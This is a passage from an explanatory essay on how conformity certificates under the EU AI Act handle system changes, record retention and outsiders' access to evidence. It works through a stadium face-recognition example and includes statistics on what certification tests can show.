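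Reported incidents can fall without the system improving. As deVadoss points out, a count of system failures leaves out the drawbacks of whatever people do when they stop using the system. Suppose the software wrongly stops five visitors in 10,000, while stewards checking everyone by hand would wrongly stop one. At a match with 40,000 spectators, switching to manual checks would prevent 16 wrongful refusals, but everyone would have to queue for a check. The incident count would reflect the drop in wrongful refusals but not the queues.

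### When a change requires a new assessment

A certificate can lose its force before it expires if the system is substantially modified, and the modified system then needs a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

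Under point 4.7 of Annex VII, the company must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose, and about any such change that it discovers later. This duty applies even before anyone has established that the change is a substantial modification. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The company must also report planned changes to its quality management system and to the list of AI systems that the quality system covers.

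For example, the company might replace its face-matching model to make the software faster. The notified body could ask for new false-match tests and, if the results were good, issue a supplement. If the company wanted to sell the software for identifying shoplifters, the intended purpose would change, and the earlier certificate would not cover the new use.

A new assessment does not have to repeat everything. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels research centre CERRE, cites the Commission's general guide to EU product law, under which manufacturers do not have to redo tests on aspects that a change has not affected. A company that changed its model might have to measure errors again but could reuse its description of how stewards confirm a match.

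#### Changes planned in advance

Providers can avoid a new assessment by describing future changes in the original one. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) expressly provides that changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the system must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

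The same method could work for settings. The stadium company could test thresholds from 85 to 95 on a 100-point scale and ask the notified body to assess that range. A club could then move from 90 to 87 without raising any question about the certificate, but 80 would fall outside the tested range.

This gives companies a reason to describe future changes broadly, so that fewer changes require another assessment. If the company wrote in the file only that clubs could adjust the threshold "as needed", almost any setting might look planned. The notified body should therefore accept a range of settings only if the company has tested it.

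#### Settings and small updates

CERRE discusses a case similar to the stadium one, in which a retailer buys software that ranks job applicants. Its personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the score needed for the shortlist. The risks may have changed, even though the code and training data have not. CERRE doesn't say definitively whether this is a substantial modification, and asks the AI Office to address such cases in its guidelines, which were still in preparation in June 2026.

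If the club's change to the threshold is a substantial modification, the club becomes the provider under Article 25 and has to obtain a new assessment. Few clubs would expect changing a setting to have this effect. The original company must then provide documentation, information about known faults, and technical access. If the change is not substantial, the club may still have breached Article 26, which requires deployers to follow the instructions for use.

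The notified body may know nothing about this. It depends on the company for information, and CERRE finds no clear duty on someone who modifies a system to tell the original provider. A simple solution would be to have the software block thresholds outside the tested range, or at least alert the company when a club chooses one.

Small updates can also add up to a large change. If ten updates each raise the number of false matches by 5%, the total increase is about 63%. CERRE suggests that the AI Office could consider periodic checks on whether small updates have together become substantial. It otherwise wants routine changes to stay outside the rules, so that companies are not discouraged from improving their products. Technology companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the report appeared, though CERRE states that its research is independent.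 The argument for exempting routine changes is still sound for updates that fix security holes, since a long reassessment would leave customers exposed.

A system can also become less reliable when a different system changes. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of an operation and a second to warn nurses if the patient deteriorates afterwards. The second system uses the first one's risk score to set the sensitivity of its alarms. An update makes the first system more accurate for older patients but changes the distribution of its scores, so the alarms may become less reliable. Because the update was planned and the alarm system is unchanged, it may be that neither system needs a new assessment, even though patients face a new risk.

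### Whether it is still the same system

These cases raise the general question of what a certificate refers to once software has changed. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, answers it with a theory from the philosophy of artefacts. He identifies an AI system by its function, the requirements it must meet to work properly in its setting, and how well it meets them. Under his theory, an updated system is the same one only if all three are unchanged.

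One of Ferrario's examples is software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the software every night for about a month and adds new fairness rules, while hospital engineers make their own changes. The provider insists that it is still the same system because its overall accuracy has remained stable. Many clinicians disagree, partly because its explanations have become useless. By Ferrario's test, the original system has probably ceased to exist unless the provider had planned for these changes.

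The test shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a system is still the same. But taken literally it is too strict, because almost any update slightly changes a system's performance, so even an improvement would create a new system. Ferrario also combines performance on the different requirements into one overall level. A system could stay at that level while becoming worse for one group and better for another, which would be an important change for the first group. The Act uses a more practical criterion, whether the change affects compliance, but leaves the threshold unclear.

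deVadoss proposes a more mechanical rule. A certification claim would apply only to one exact configuration, under stated conditions of use and until a stated date. It would lapse automatically if the configuration changed, if monitoring revealed too many failures or if the date passed. If the configuration included the threshold, the stadium's claim would end as soon as the club changed it. This would be clear to everyone, but a club that often adjusted its settings would keep losing its certification. The automatic check would also miss anything outside the recorded configuration, such as a badly placed camera. deVadoss tested the proposal only on simulated data.

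Whether two systems count as the same also matters when several copies are in use at once. Suppose twelve clubs use the stadium software, each with its own threshold and list, and an authority finds too many false matches at one of them. The authority has to decide whether the finding applies to the other eleven. Ferrario argues that the Act has no criterion for this for Annex III systems, which product law does not cover. The grace period for older systems applies by type and model, but a similar rule would not resolve this case, because clubs can use the same design with very different settings.

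### A complaint seven months later

Suppose the notified body certifies the stadium software on 10 January 2028, for thresholds of 85 or higher. The club starts with a threshold of 90. On 13 March, after the software has missed a banned man, the club lowers the threshold to 80. On 8 April, the steward turns the supporter away. She complains on 8 November, after hearing that the same thing has happened to others.

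| Date in 2028 | Record | Who holds it | Position on 8 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Certificate, the notified body's decision and the technical documentation | The company, with the notified body keeping its own file | The company must keep them for ten years after the system goes on the market |
| 13 March | Log entry for the new threshold, if the software records such changes | The club, the company or both | Whoever holds it may have deleted it after 13 September |
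| 8 April | Log of the match, with the supporter's image and the people who verified it | The club, the company or both | Whoever holds it may have deleted it after 8 October |
| 8 April | The steward's notes, if there are any | The club | The Act sets no retention period |
| June | Report of a follow-up audit, if one took place | The company and the notified body | The company must keep it for the same ten years |
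| Any month | Monitoring data that the club sent to the company | The company | Article 72 sets no retention period |

These dates assume that the club and the company chose the six-month minimum and that no other law required a different period.

In March, the notified body would learn about the new threshold only if the company found out about it too, so a June audit at the company's offices could find everything in order. In April, the club might not realise the match was false, and would then have nothing to report. The supporter might not even know software was involved.

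By November, the documents from January can show how the software performed in tests at thresholds of 85 and above, but not at 80. Even if the club's threshold is still 80, that alone does not prove it was 80 in April. The list of banned supporters has probably changed since then too. If the log is gone, an investigator might have only the steward's memory and whatever data the club sent to the company. The investigator could not treat the missing log as a sign that the club had something to hide, because the club may have followed the law.

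An earlier complaint would have improved her chances, but Articles 19 and 26(6) contain no rule that a complaint stops the six-month period. In July 2026, legislators amended the Act to let the AI Office order a company to retain data when the Office itself supervises the system. The amendment does not expressly give the same power to the national authority that supervises the stadium system, so that authority would have to rely on its general powers of investigation. Even a prompt order in November could not recover an image that the club had deleted in October.

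## What an outside party can obtain

The supporter who complained after seven months probably waited too long. Suppose instead she acts on Monday 10 April 2028, two days after the steward turned her away. She may know from a sign at the gate that software was involved, because Article 26(11) of the Act requires the club to tell visitors that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

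She should first look for information about what happened at the gate on Saturday, because the club may delete it in October. Information about the software's design, such as its accuracy in tests, will still exist in a year, so she can look for it later.

The Act's provisions on complaints, explanations and the public database formally apply already, but they cover no high-risk systems until the classification rules take effect. Data protection rights are available now, and they would also be her main resource if the software fell under the grace period for older systems.

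### Asking the club for her data

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The first copy is free, and the supporter does not have to give a reason. The club has one month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex, so she should have an answer by 10 July.

Her letter should also ask the club not to delete anything. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a person who needs data for a legal claim can require the holder to keep it after the holder no longer needs it. This partly makes up for a gap in the AI Act, which has no rule that a complaint stops the six-month retention period. However, the right covers only data about her, and she has to write before the club deletes it.

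Two 2023 rulings by the EU's Court of Justice help to predict what a person would receive if she requested her own personal data. In case C-487/21, the Court held that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly, which can require extracts from a database. In case C-579/21, a bank customer wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. The Court held that he could learn when and why they had done so, but not normally their names.

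The supporter could therefore expect the image from the gate, the time of the match and the match score, if the software recorded one. She might not learn which stewards confirmed the match, though she could ask whether one person or two did. The club would probably refuse to send her the photograph on its list, because it shows somebody else. Without it, she cannot judge the resemblance or notice if the club attached the photograph to the wrong name. The club could also argue that the match threshold is a software setting rather than data about her.

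### Asking for an explanation

The GDPR also lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic involved when a decision with legal or similarly significant effects is based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice explained this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

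The Court held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The agency could, for instance, show how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The Court also ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides what the customer may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR. The ruling matters because a company can obstruct transparency by treating even basic functions of its system as proprietary,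 as a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes.

The supporter may not be able to use this ruling, because a steward, not the system, decided to turn her away. She could argue that he merely followed the alert. In an earlier case on credit scoring, C-634/21, the Court accepted that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it. Her argument would be weaker if two people had properly checked the match, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires, so she could demand less under this part of the GDPR from a club that followed the Act closely.

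Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap, because it also covers decisions people make based on an AI system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to Annex III systems, except those in critical infrastructure, and only where no other EU law already provides it. If the tumour-marking software misread a patient's scan, the patient could not rely on this right, because the software is high-risk under Annex I.

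The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Missing one football match may not be serious enough. A ban for the rest of the season would make a stronger case, as would rejection by an employer that used the CV-ranking software.

An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because the GDPR already provides an equivalent right. This is convincing for fully automated credit decisions, but less so for the stadium, where the GDPR right may not apply because a person was involved. The consumer organisation BEUC wants explanations that let consumers effectively challenge decisions (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026), but the wording of Article 86 does not guarantee this. The club could truthfully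 explain that the software reported a match and that two stewards confirmed it, without disclosing the score, the threshold or how often the software is wrong.

### Complaining to an authority

If the club's answers are unsatisfactory, the supporter can complain to the market surveillance authority. Article 85 gives this right to anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act, so a journalist or researcher could also complain. The authority must take complaints into account and handle them under its own procedures, according to the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* page. The article sets no deadline and does not entitle the complainant to a decision or a copy of the authority's findings.

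An outside party also has to find the authority. By mid-2026, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of a single point of contact, the office each country must name for questions about the Act. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had done so provisionally, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). More countries will probably have followed by 2028.

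A complaint is worth making because the market surveillance authority can obtain far more than an outsider can. Under Article 74, the company must give it full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as its task requires. The authority can also obtain source code if it needs the code to assess the system's compliance and other tests and checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The European Commission's *Article 74* page sets out both conditions.

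Article 74 also extends the general powers in Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's market surveillance law, to everyone the Act regulates, including deployers. These powers let authorities demand relevant documents and data, make unannounced inspections, and acquire product samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. The authority could therefore compare the company's test reports with the club's log and settings, whereas the notified body normally sees only evidence from the company and the supporter sees only her own data. An authority that used all its powers could find out whether the club had lowered the threshold below the tested range and whether the photograph on the list was the right one.

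The supporter might never learn the result of the authority's investigation. Article 78, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires authorities, notified bodies and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Authorities must also delete the data they collect as soon as they no longer need it. If the authority closed its investigation before she went to court, it might already have deleted its copy of the log.

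There are good reasons for confidentiality. A company would resist handing over its source code if a competitor could obtain it by filing a complaint, and the club's list contains sensitive data about other people. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in the Act's rules for general-purpose models, where more sensitive information goes to narrower audiences who must keep it confidential. The public then depends on the authority to use what it receives. Article 78 protects secrets, but it does not prevent an authority from publishing a finding that a club used an untested threshold, as long as the finding reveals no secrets.

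The July 2026 amendment requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on infringements and binding commitments, including the names of the parties, the main content and any penalties. It does not require the same of national authorities, which will supervise the stadium system. Companies under investigation can see parts of the AI Office's file, but the amendment does not give complainants that right.

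For the supporter, a complaint to the data protection authority may be more useful. Under the GDPR, that authority must tell her about the progress or outcome of her complaint. If it doesn't within three months, she can take it to court. The authority can also order the club to answer her access request. But its task is to examine how her data is handled, and it may have little interest in whether the software meets the accuracy requirements of the AI Act.

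### Going to court

A new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will give some claimants access to a manufacturer's internal evidence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Older products remain under a 1985 directive that has no rule on disclosure. The new directive applies whether or not a system counts as high-risk, so it can cover a product first sold in 2027 even if the AI Act's requirements don't apply to that product.

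Suppose the tumour-marking software misses a tumour, a doctor relies on it, and the patient's treatment begins six months late. The patient sues the manufacturer. Once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. This might include the technical documentation, test results for similar tumours and reports of earlier errors. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who may read a document.

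The patient still has to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive helps her with several presumptions, which the manufacturer can rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.
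- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- If the case is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the patient shows them to be likely.

The AI Act's requirements could matter a great deal under the first of these rules. If the manufacturer's software lacked the logging functions that the law requires, for example, that could count in the patient's favour. A certificate does not prevent her from proving a breach. The disclosure rule applies only to the defendant, so if the hospital holds the log and she sues only the manufacturer, she must obtain the log through her data protection rights or national court procedure.

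The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Financial loss, discrimination or an invasion of privacy is not enough on its own to create liability under the directive. The supporter at the gate lost an afternoon and the price of a ticket, so she could not claim under it, and neither could an applicant whom the CV software unfairly rejected.

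The Commission's draft AI Liability Directive of September 2022 might also have helped people bringing fault-based claims under national law, which could have included claims against a club or an employer. It would have let courts order providers and deployers of high-risk systems to preserve and disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had led to the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

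The supporter has no right under the AI Act, the GDPR or the new product liability rules to make the club disclose its threshold or its error rates in a lawsuit, though defenders of the withdrawal could argue that companies already faced all three sets of rules. She can claim compensation under the GDPR if the club broke data protection law and she suffered harm, including distress. To obtain evidence about the software, she would depend on national procedure, which allows much more disclosure in Ireland, for instance, than in Germany.

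Under EU discrimination law, if she can establish facts that suggest ethnic discrimination in access to a service, the club must prove that there was none. In *Meister* (C-415/10), a 2012 case about a job applicant of Russian origin, the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, but that a refusal to give any information can be one of the facts that suggest discrimination. A club or an employer that refuses to answer any questions about its software therefore takes a legal risk.

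### What a researcher can look up

The researcher suspects the software is wrong more often on some faces than on others. She was not turned away herself, so she has no personal data to request. Her first source is the EU database of Annex III systems, where the company must register its software before selling it. Most of the database must be free to search and machine-readable.

According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the company's entry includes:

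- the software's name, intended purpose and status, and the countries where it is available
- a short description of the data it uses and how it works
- the certificate's type, number and expiry date, the name or number of the notified body, and a scanned copy of the certificate
- the declaration of conformity
- the instructions for use

The instructions may be the most informative of these documents. Under Article 13 of the Act, they must state the accuracy level the company tested the system against and the known circumstances that can reduce it. Where appropriate, they also report performance for specific groups of people. If the instructions give only one false-match rate for all faces, the researcher can ask the company about the rates for specific groups.

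The researcher can also use the declaration of conformity, which lists the harmonised standards that the company applied and any notified body that took part. If a face recognition company declares that it assessed its own system, she can check whether the listed standards cover all the requirements, as they should. She may have to buy the standards or request access to them. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P) that the Commission had wrongly refused access to harmonised standards, including standards on toy safety, because they form part of EU law.

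She can then check in NANDO whether the notified body's designation covered remote biometric identification. NANDO has no information on how well the body examined a particular system.

The scanned certificate may give a researcher little information. The notified body's conclusions and conditions can be in annexes to the certificate, and Annex VIII of the Act requires a scan of the certificate without expressly mentioning those annexes, so a company could upload one page with a number and a date. The company also updates its own entry in the EU database, which has no field for a suspended certificate. A researcher should ask the notified body whether a certificate is still valid before relying on its expiry date.

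#### What the database leaves out

The company's entry does not show which clubs use the software. Only public authorities, EU institutions and those acting for them must register as deployers, so a private club could use the software without appearing in the database. Other deployers may register voluntarily, according to a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If a city ran the stadium, it would have to register its use and publish summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments.

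Entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, including biometric systems, go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, these entries also omit the certificate's details and the scanned copy, so even an authority with access would have to get the certificate from another source. The public therefore has the least information about systems that can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Secrecy can be justified for details that would help people evade a search, but the name of a notified body and a certificate's expiry date would seldom help them.

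AI systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure go into national registers. AI in products such as lifts and medical devices does not have to be in the EU database unless it also has a use listed in Annex III.

The July 2026 amendment shortened the entries for systems that a provider considers exempt from high-risk status. For example, the provider of a tool that converts CVs must still name the legal condition it relies on, but no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons or list the countries where it offers the tool. The recitals describe this as more proportionate, since the provider must still document its reasoning for authorities. An outsider can still see that a provider claims its tool performs a "narrow procedural task", but has less information for disputing that claim.

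The Commission has put a trial version of the database online. Its home page, the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, advertises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU", but the database cannot provide one because private deployers are missing from it. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the trial version also state that providers of biometric systems need a notified body's certificate to register, but a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards and assessed its own system does not need one.

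#### Getting someone else to investigate

The researcher has no right to test the software or see the company's test data. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms, but the AI Act has no similar scheme for high-risk systems. She could ask supporters to share the replies to their own access requests. A hundred replies might show that false matches are common at one ground, but like the club's log, they would not show how the error rate differs between groups.

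She could also take her suspicion to an equality body. Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, obtain information and documentation under the Act if they need it for their work. Since July 2026 they have had to request it from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain missing material from the provider or deployer without undue delay. They can still use any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly.

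If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has violated fundamental rights, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. For the researcher's question, this could be the most valuable power in the Act, because a test with suitable images could measure the error rate for each group. She would have to persuade the equality body first, and the body would have to keep confidential material secret. Sending the request through another authority may also slow it down, especially if that authority has few staff. But a market surveillance authority should know better than an equality body what to ask a face recognition company for.

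### What a journalist can ask for

The journalist has heard of several refusals at the same stadium. With the supporters' permission, he can read the answers to their access requests and compare the times, scores and images. If a public body owns the stadium or paid for the software, he can request the contract and any correspondence about errors under the national freedom of information law. Such laws usually do not cover a private club, the company or a private notified body.

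EU citizens and residents can request documents from EU institutions under Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 without giving a reason. This right could become relevant for systems under the AI Office, because the notified body assesses them on the Commission's behalf and may send the Commission a report. The Commission can refuse access to protect commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure.

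Patrick Breyer, then a German member of the European Parliament, tested these rules by asking the European Research Executive Agency (REA) for documents on the legal and ethical assessment and the results of iBorderCtrl, an AI research project for border control. The EU had spent about €4.5 million on the project, in which a virtual border guard questioned travellers while software analysed their faces for signs of lying. The REA, which managed the funding, withheld most of the documents, mainly to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved.

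In 2021 the EU's General Court found that the agency had withheld too much, because parts of the documents contained nothing commercially sensitive, but it let the agency keep the rest secret. The court accepted that the public has an interest in debating whether such technology is desirable and deserves public money, but held that the results the project had to publish could serve that debate. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023 in *Breyer v REA* (C-135/22 P).

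The case concerned a research project and predates the AI Act's database, so it does not settle what the Commission must disclose about a certified system in use. An applicant could argue that the public interest is stronger once a system affects real travellers or spectators. Still, the court allowed secrecy even for a publicly funded lie detector, so a journalist should not expect to get a private company's full assessment report. The journalist would do better to request specific parts that are unlikely to contain trade secrets, such as the test conditions or the reasons for a limit on the threshold.

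An employee of the company or the club may know more than these documents contain. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report infringements. Under that protection, an employee who goes to the press is usually covered only if an earlier report to an authority brought no appropriate action, or if the public is in imminent danger. EU trade secrets law also makes an exception for journalism and for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest, and Article 78 of the AI Act refers to that exception. The journalist would still need to confirm what the employee told him, ideally with a log entry or a test report.

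### The routes compared

The table also includes published studies, which anyone can read but which exist only if somebody has carried them out.

| Source | What it contains | Who may ask | Main condition | Design or event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Purpose, certificate, declaration of conformity, instructions | Anyone | The entry is in the public section | Design |
| NANDO | Notified bodies and the scope of their designations | Anyone | None | Neither, only the assessor's authority to act |
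| Access to personal data (GDPR, Article 15) | The image, time and result of a match | The person concerned | The organisation still holds the data | Event |
| Explanation (AI Act, Article 86) | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | A significant effect that the person considers harmful | Event |
| Complaint (AI Act, Article 85) | No documents, but possibly an investigation | Anyone | Grounds to suspect an infringement | Both, but only the authority sees the evidence |
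| Request by a fundamental-rights body (AI Act, Article 77) | Documentation and possibly a test | Designated public bodies | Necessary for the body's work | Both, under confidentiality |
| Disclosure under the Product Liability Directive | Relevant evidence that the defendant holds | An injured person who sues | A plausible claim for a covered type of damage | Both |
| EU documents (Regulation 1049/2001) | Documents held by EU institutions | EU citizens and residents | No exception, such as commercial interests, applies | Mostly design |
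| Published studies | Performance on the cases studied | Anyone | Someone has done and published the research | Mostly design |

### What outsiders have found about certified medical AI

No one has yet tested what outsiders can learn from certificates for high-risk systems under the AI Act. But researchers have checked how much evidence the public can find about radiology software, which has carried the CE marking under medical device law for years.

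*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen et al., 2021) looked for peer-reviewed studies of 100 CE-marked products and found none for 64 of them. About half of the 237 papers on the other 36 products had no funding or authors from the manufacturer. Most papers measured how accurately the software detected or classified something on a scan. Only 18 of the 100 products had evidence that they changed doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs.

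Antonissen, Tryfonos, Houben and colleagues (2025) repeated the review with papers published up to March 2023. By then there were 173 products and 639 papers:

| Measure | First review | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Products with peer-reviewed evidence | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence beyond accuracy, such as effects on decisions or patients | 18% | 31% |
| Papers independent of the manufacturer | 49% | 45% |
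| Papers using data from several centres | 30% | 41% |
| Papers that followed new cases instead of using old data | 19% | 16% |

The first row shows a large improvement in three years, but a third of the certified products still had no published evidence. The small fall in independent research could be due to chance. Studies on new cases are especially useful to a hospital choosing software because they come closest to showing how a product performs in daily work, but their share did not grow.

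Fehr, Citro, Malpani and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, examined a smaller sample in more detail, scoring the public documentation of 14 CE-marked radiology products on how fully it described matters such as training data, testing and limits on use. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Information on the training data was often missing, and manufacturers rarely warned that a product might work less well for some patient groups or in some medical settings. With only 14 products, the median could easily differ in another sample, but even the highest-scoring documentation left out more than a third of what the researchers looked for.

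A product without public evidence may still be good, and a notified body may have read unpublished trials of it. Some products in the first review had their CE marking under older rules that let manufacturers assess low-risk software themselves. Medical device law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which excludes most radiology software. A hospital that wants to know why a notified body accepted a product therefore usually has to ask the manufacturer.

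*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information about leading AI developers rarely reveals the exact conditions of an evaluation or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. The paper covers the most advanced general-purpose models, but a manufacturer of radiology software can also choose which studies to publish.

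## Whether a certificate shows what a system did

Suppose the supporter finds the stadium software in the EU database and downloads its certificate, hoping to learn why the software stopped her on 8 April. An argument that runs through much recent research on AI audits implies that the certificate cannot help her:

1. A certificate concerns a type of system as it stood on a particular date.
2. The assessor relies largely on material that the provider supplies.
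3. The assessor's findings are confidential.
4. The provider and the deployer keep the records of use.
5. Therefore, a certificate gives an outside party no independent view of anything the system did on a particular occasion.

### Who makes the argument

Different authors defend different parts of the argument. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which proposes licensed bodies to verify AI systems, supports premise 1. It warns that checks made at a single point in time go out of date as systems change, and would tie every finding to a defined service and version. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, calls conformity assessments under the Act "document-based and episodic", which covers premises 1 and 2. He is promoting a rival scheme of machine-readable licences, so he has a reason to stress the faults of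 the existing one. But *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) also argues, in line with premise 2, that more documentation in a process the provider controls need not amount to independent verification.

The supporter may not even be able to tell whether the certificate covers the software that ran at the gate. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documentation and ordinary customer access were generally not enough to verify that the model a company had evaluated was the one it was serving. The paper calls this "transparency without verifiability". A certificate under the Act must include data that identify the system, but the supporter cannot inspect the club's installation to see whether it matches.

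*Position* (2026) looks at governance rules more generally and examines what access each rule's accepted evidence depends on and whether an independent verifier could realistically get it. But Ghanem and Al-Bander write that "even privileged access does not settle what happened", because the system under audit usually generates the evidence itself. They point out that Article 43 of the Act regulates who assesses a system but not how independent the evidence has to be.

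*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) comes closest to the conclusion. In its invented example, a firm claims that in March a person approved every email with an attachment before its AI agent sent it outside the firm. An auditor who has only the agent's settings can establish that the agent was able to email any address and that the firm had set up an approval step, but has to call the claim undecidable because the settings contain no record of any email. As the paper puts it, "only a run record shows what it did". Likewise, the stadium certificate can confirm that the software lets two people check a match, but not that two people checked this one.

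### Two versions of the conclusion

The conclusion has a weak version, that a certificate does not prove what a system did, and a strong version, that an outsider can learn nothing from it about what the system did.

People easily confuse the claim that a certificate doesn't prove what a system did with the claim that it is no evidence of what the system did. A driving licence doesn't prove that its holder stopped at a red light last Saturday, but it is some evidence of how the holder drives. If a certificate is similar, someone who wants to know what a system did should read it and look for other evidence as well, whereas if it is no evidence at all, she can ignore it.

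### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose testers send 1,000 people who are not on the list past the cameras, and the software raises no false alert. If the true false-alert rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. That rate is the 95% upper bound, because a system with any higher rate would raise at least one false alert in more than 95% of such tests. deVadoss gives the general formula for the 95% upper bound after n trials without a failure as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

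Fifty matches with 40,000 spectators each produce 2,000,000 passages through the gates. A rate of 0.3% would mean about 6,000 false alerts. The real number may be far lower, but the test can do little to narrow it down:

| True false-alert rate | Chance of passing 1,000 trials with no false alert | Expected false alerts in 2,000,000 passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 200 |
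| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2,000 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 6,000 |

A system that will wrongly stop 200 people is only about two and a half times as likely to pass as one that will wrongly stop 2,000. The testers would need about 30,000 trials with no false alerts to bring the upper bound on the false alert rate down to 1 in 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand images of the same hundred people are not a thousand independent trials. The bound no longer applies if the club lowers the match threshold or loads a longer list.

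Even knowing the exact rate of false alerts would not show which alerts were false. At 1 false alert per 10,000 faces, the system would wrongly flag about four people at that match, and no test done before the sale can show whether the supporter was one of them. The weak conclusion is therefore correct.

The rate affects how much an alert should count against her, so the strong conclusion is wrong. Suppose ten banned people try to enter and the software recognises nine of them. At 1 false alert per 10,000 faces, the stewards see 13 alerts, of which 4 are false, so an alert has a 31% chance of being wrong. If the club's list is five times as long as the one in the test, about 20 of 29 alerts will be false, or 69%. Someone who knew only that the software had flagged her should believe the alert in the first case but doubt it in the second.

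To make this estimate, she would need the tested rate and the length of the list used in the test, which a certificate might not include. She would also have to guess how many banned people tried to get in, because no certificate can include that number.

### Conformance as a failure rate

A certificate that states only that a system meets the requirements is hard to use in such a calculation. Under the October 2026 proposal by deVadoss, a claim would cover one exact configuration and lapse on a stated date. It would also give a maximum failure rate for the system under a declared mix of conditions, at a stated confidence.

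In his standard example, the maximum failure rate is 5% and the auditor runs 400 trials. The system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate, at 97.5% confidence, is no higher than 5%, which means it can fail at most 11 trials, or 2.75%. The gap between 2.75% and 5% allows for luck. A larger test would need a smaller gap, so a company with a mediocre system would have to pay for more trials to pass.

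The organisation using the system declares the mix of conditions and can make its system look better by declaring easy ones. A stadium might declare mostly afternoon matches and then play half its games under floodlights. deVadoss proposes comparing the declaration with the conditions the cameras operated in and applying a penalty for the difference. He simulated 500 deployments with invented failure rates. Deployments that really failed too often had a 46% chance of certification without a penalty and a 0.2% chance with a heavy one.

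A bad system may also pass by luck if it is tested enough times. deVadoss simulated systems that re-entered certification 24 times, and about three in ten of the versions submitted had a failure rate right at the limit. When the auditor repeated the same test each time, at least one of these versions wrongly passed in 23% of the runs. Making the test stricter after each attempt cut this to 1%, but then only 21% of the acceptable versions passed. The Act lets a provider correct a refused system and apply again, but it has no rule for the added chance of passing by luck.

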